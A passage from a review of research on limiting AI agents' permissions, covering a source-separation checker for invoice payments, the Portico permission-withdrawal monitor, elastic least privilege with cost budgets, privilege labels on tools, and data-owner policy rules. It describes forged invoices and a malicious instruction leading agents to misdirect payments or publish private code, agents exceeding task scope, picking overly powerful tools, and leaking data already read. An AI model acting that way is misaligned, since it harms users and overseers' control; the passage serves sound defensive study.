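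The same rule would prevent a forged invoice from determining who is paid. Applied strictly, it would also prevent a genuine invoice from doing so, because an invoice is a file from the run and can't supply a destination. The finance manager would have to name the supplier or approve a way of finding it, such as "the supplier on the matching purchase order". Zheng and colleagues allow selection rules that the user has authorised.

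IntentCap accepted none of 3,746 unsafe events replayed from four existing test collections, and it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate test. When all four sources were treated as one trusted source, the checker wrongly accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. This is good evidence that the checker's refusals in these tests depend on keeping the sources separate.

The paper describes its evaluation as preliminary. Replaying recorded events doesn't show whether a live agent would finish its job, and the paper leaves attacks designed to confuse the source labels for future work. The forwarded email is difficult to label because the clerk sent it but the supplier wrote it. The prototype doesn't let text of uncertain origin supply destinations or approvals, which is safe but will cause false denials.

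### Taking permissions back after use

Even an exact permission becomes excess when the agent has finished with it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, describes Portico, a monitor that withdraws coding agents' temporary permissions. In one example, an agent has to change how a program handles timeouts:

1. The agent starts with permission to edit one source file and its test.
2. It asks for a second source file. The contract lists this file as available on request, so the monitor issues a handle, a temporary reference that permits access to it.
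3. The agent edits the second file using the handle.
4. The monitor runs the tests. When they pass, it withdraws the handle.
5. If the agent tries to use the old handle again, the monitor refuses.

The monitor relies on trusted events, such as a test it ran itself or a person's approval, so the language model can't close or extend a permission by reporting that it has or hasn't finished. For the invoice agent, the bank's confirmation of the payment would be a suitable event.

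Portico gives agents few permissions at the start, but they can still do most of their work because they can request temporary ones. In 37 coding tasks, each repeated five times, agents succeeded in 21% of runs with only their initial permissions and in 87% when they could request more. With a fixed, broader list of permissions, they succeeded in 97%, but 8% of those runs went outside the task's scope, compared with none under Portico.

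To test the effect of withdrawing permissions alone, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs. Afterwards, Portico refused all ten attempts to reread a file and the other version allowed all ten, which follows almost directly from how he built them. The test confirms that withdrawal works and didn't prevent the agents from finishing these tasks, but it doesn't show how often a real agent would misuse a leftover permission.

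Withdrawing permissions reduced task completion more on real software projects. Across 42 combinations of contract and model, Portico completed 31 tasks, while the version without withdrawal completed all 42. Some contracts withdrew a permission too early or gave the agent no way to get it back, and sometimes the agent didn't ask again. An invoice agent could have the same problem if a bank confirmed a payment and then returned it because the account had closed.

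The absence of violations under Portico also depends on the contracts. In the main tests, the same contract determined what the monitor blocked and what the scorer counted as a violation. If a contract wrongly allowed access to a file, the monitor wouldn't block that access and the scorer wouldn't count it as a violation. Santos-Grueiro used separate scoring files for some of the withdrawal tests. He didn't measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

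An agent can still use what it has read from a file after its permission to read that file is withdrawn. For example, if the invoice agent has already read the payroll, it can still put a salary in a payment reference.

### Showing the agent what permissions cost

Parkinson and colleagues' elastic least privilege combines temporary permissions with a record of what the agent has been exposed to. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can request more within an envelope its owner sets. A ceiling forbids certain combinations. Extra permissions expire automatically, and holding them uses up a budget that refills over time.

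The model also sees the price of each option, so it can choose a cheaper one or give back a permission it no longer needs. In slightly simplified notation, the cost per minute is:

`cost = s × sum of (h × w)`

The sum covers all the extra permissions the agent holds. `w` is a permission's power, for example 1 for reading and 3 for writing. `h` starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made many recent requests. `s` rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. The example ceiling forbids combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. `s` is 1.5 when the session has one of the three and 3 when it has two. The system always refuses the third.

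In a worked example, an agent repairs a program. It reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then holds both read and write permission for six minutes at 14 units a minute. The total is 93 units. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have come to 240 units.

Parkinson and colleagues say that these settings are invented and the simulation is short. In the same simulation, a malicious instruction makes an agent collect private code and try to publish it. The ceiling prevents publication, but the budget only limits the agent to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each.

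Metering access by the minute works better for data than for payments, because a payment takes only a moment. Parkinson and colleagues recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one. The invoice agent would still need payment limits in euros.

The ceiling applies to everything a session has been exposed to, even after the agent gives up the permission, so it addresses the payroll problem that withdrawing the permission doesn't solve. But the invoice agent reads invoices from outsiders, consults confidential finance records and makes payments, so it would probably hit the example ceiling in its normal work. The company would have to approve an exception or pass checked data to a separate session that makes the payments.

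### Do agents respond to the information?

In October 2026, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested part of this idea on eight models, using Yang and colleagues' 544 scenarios. It compared five conditions: no information about privilege, an instruction to use the least privilege, a privilege class and cost in each tool's description, the instruction and the labelled descriptions together, and irrelevant information in the same format as the labels.

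Showing agents each tool's privilege and cost reduced how often they chose overly powerful tools. The largest reduction, in one model, was 19.3 percentage points, which halved its rate. Adding irrelevant information had no such effect, so the improvement didn't come just from longer descriptions. On most models, though, the privilege and cost information mainly delayed the problem, as agents tried the ordinary tools first and then turned to the powerful ones.

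Adding the instruction helped more, raising the share of scenarios completed without a risky tool on seven of the eight models. In the best case, the share rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, so nearly half the scenarios were still either unfinished or completed with a risky tool.

None of the five conditions included an enforced budget, so the larger proposal remains untested. Information about cost can change what an agent chooses, but it doesn't remove any permissions. Its main benefit may be indirect, because if the invoice agent learns to manage without a powerful tool, the company can remove that tool with fewer false denials.

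### When the data owner's rules are missing

All these methods tighten rules about the agent and its task, but the owner of the data may have other reasons to refuse a request. Suppose the purchasing department has found errors in this month's purchase orders and wants nobody to pay against them until it has fixed them. The invoice agent's three rule layers don't cover this, so the agent's permission to use those orders is excessive even though the task seems to need it.

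Chernov (2026) studied this situation with research data in *A Policy Profile for Croissant*. Croissant is a standard format for describing datasets to machines. Chernov's addition lets a description include rules for using the dataset, such as a requirement that the data has passed quality control. He used 184 requests to compare these rules with rules about the caller, which is the program requesting the data.

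| Rules applied | Requests permitted | Permitted although the other side would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 12 | 0 |
| Only the caller's | 35 | 23 |
| Only the data owner's | 24 | 12 |

The data owner would have refused about two-thirds of the requests that were permitted without its rules. In 20 of the 23 cases, the request broke a condition that the caller's rules didn't contain. The other three depended on the current state of the dataset.

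Chernov invented the callers' rules and generated the requests, deliberately emphasising violations, so these figures don't predict how often such conflicts happen in a company. He doesn't need the figures for his more general conclusion that each side has information the other lacks, so neither set of rules can replace the other.

He also argues that rules about callers can't express conditions on the state of the data. That holds in his experiment, where the caller's rules receive no information about that state. But a decision point that looks up attributes could fetch a purchase order's status and apply such a condition. Somebody would still have to know that the condition was needed, so the company could let the purchasing department write its own layer and include that layer in the intersection.

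### Who has repeated the tests?

Noyan, Santos-Grueiro, Chernov, Zheng and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all tested systems they had designed themselves. MAPL, the policy algebra and AgentCap were also tested by their own designers. Xu and colleagues tested their defences against their own benchmark, MASDRIFT. None of the papers reports a replication by an outside team. Zhang and colleagues describe some of their experiments as independent replications, but they ran those themselves on new scenarios.

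The October study of tool choice is the closest thing to an outside check. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, who weren't involved in creating the 544 scenarios, also found models that chose more powerful tools than they needed, which supports Yang and colleagues' finding about how agents behave. Yang and colleagues also reported that extra training substantially reduced the problem, but none of the October study's five conditions tested this.
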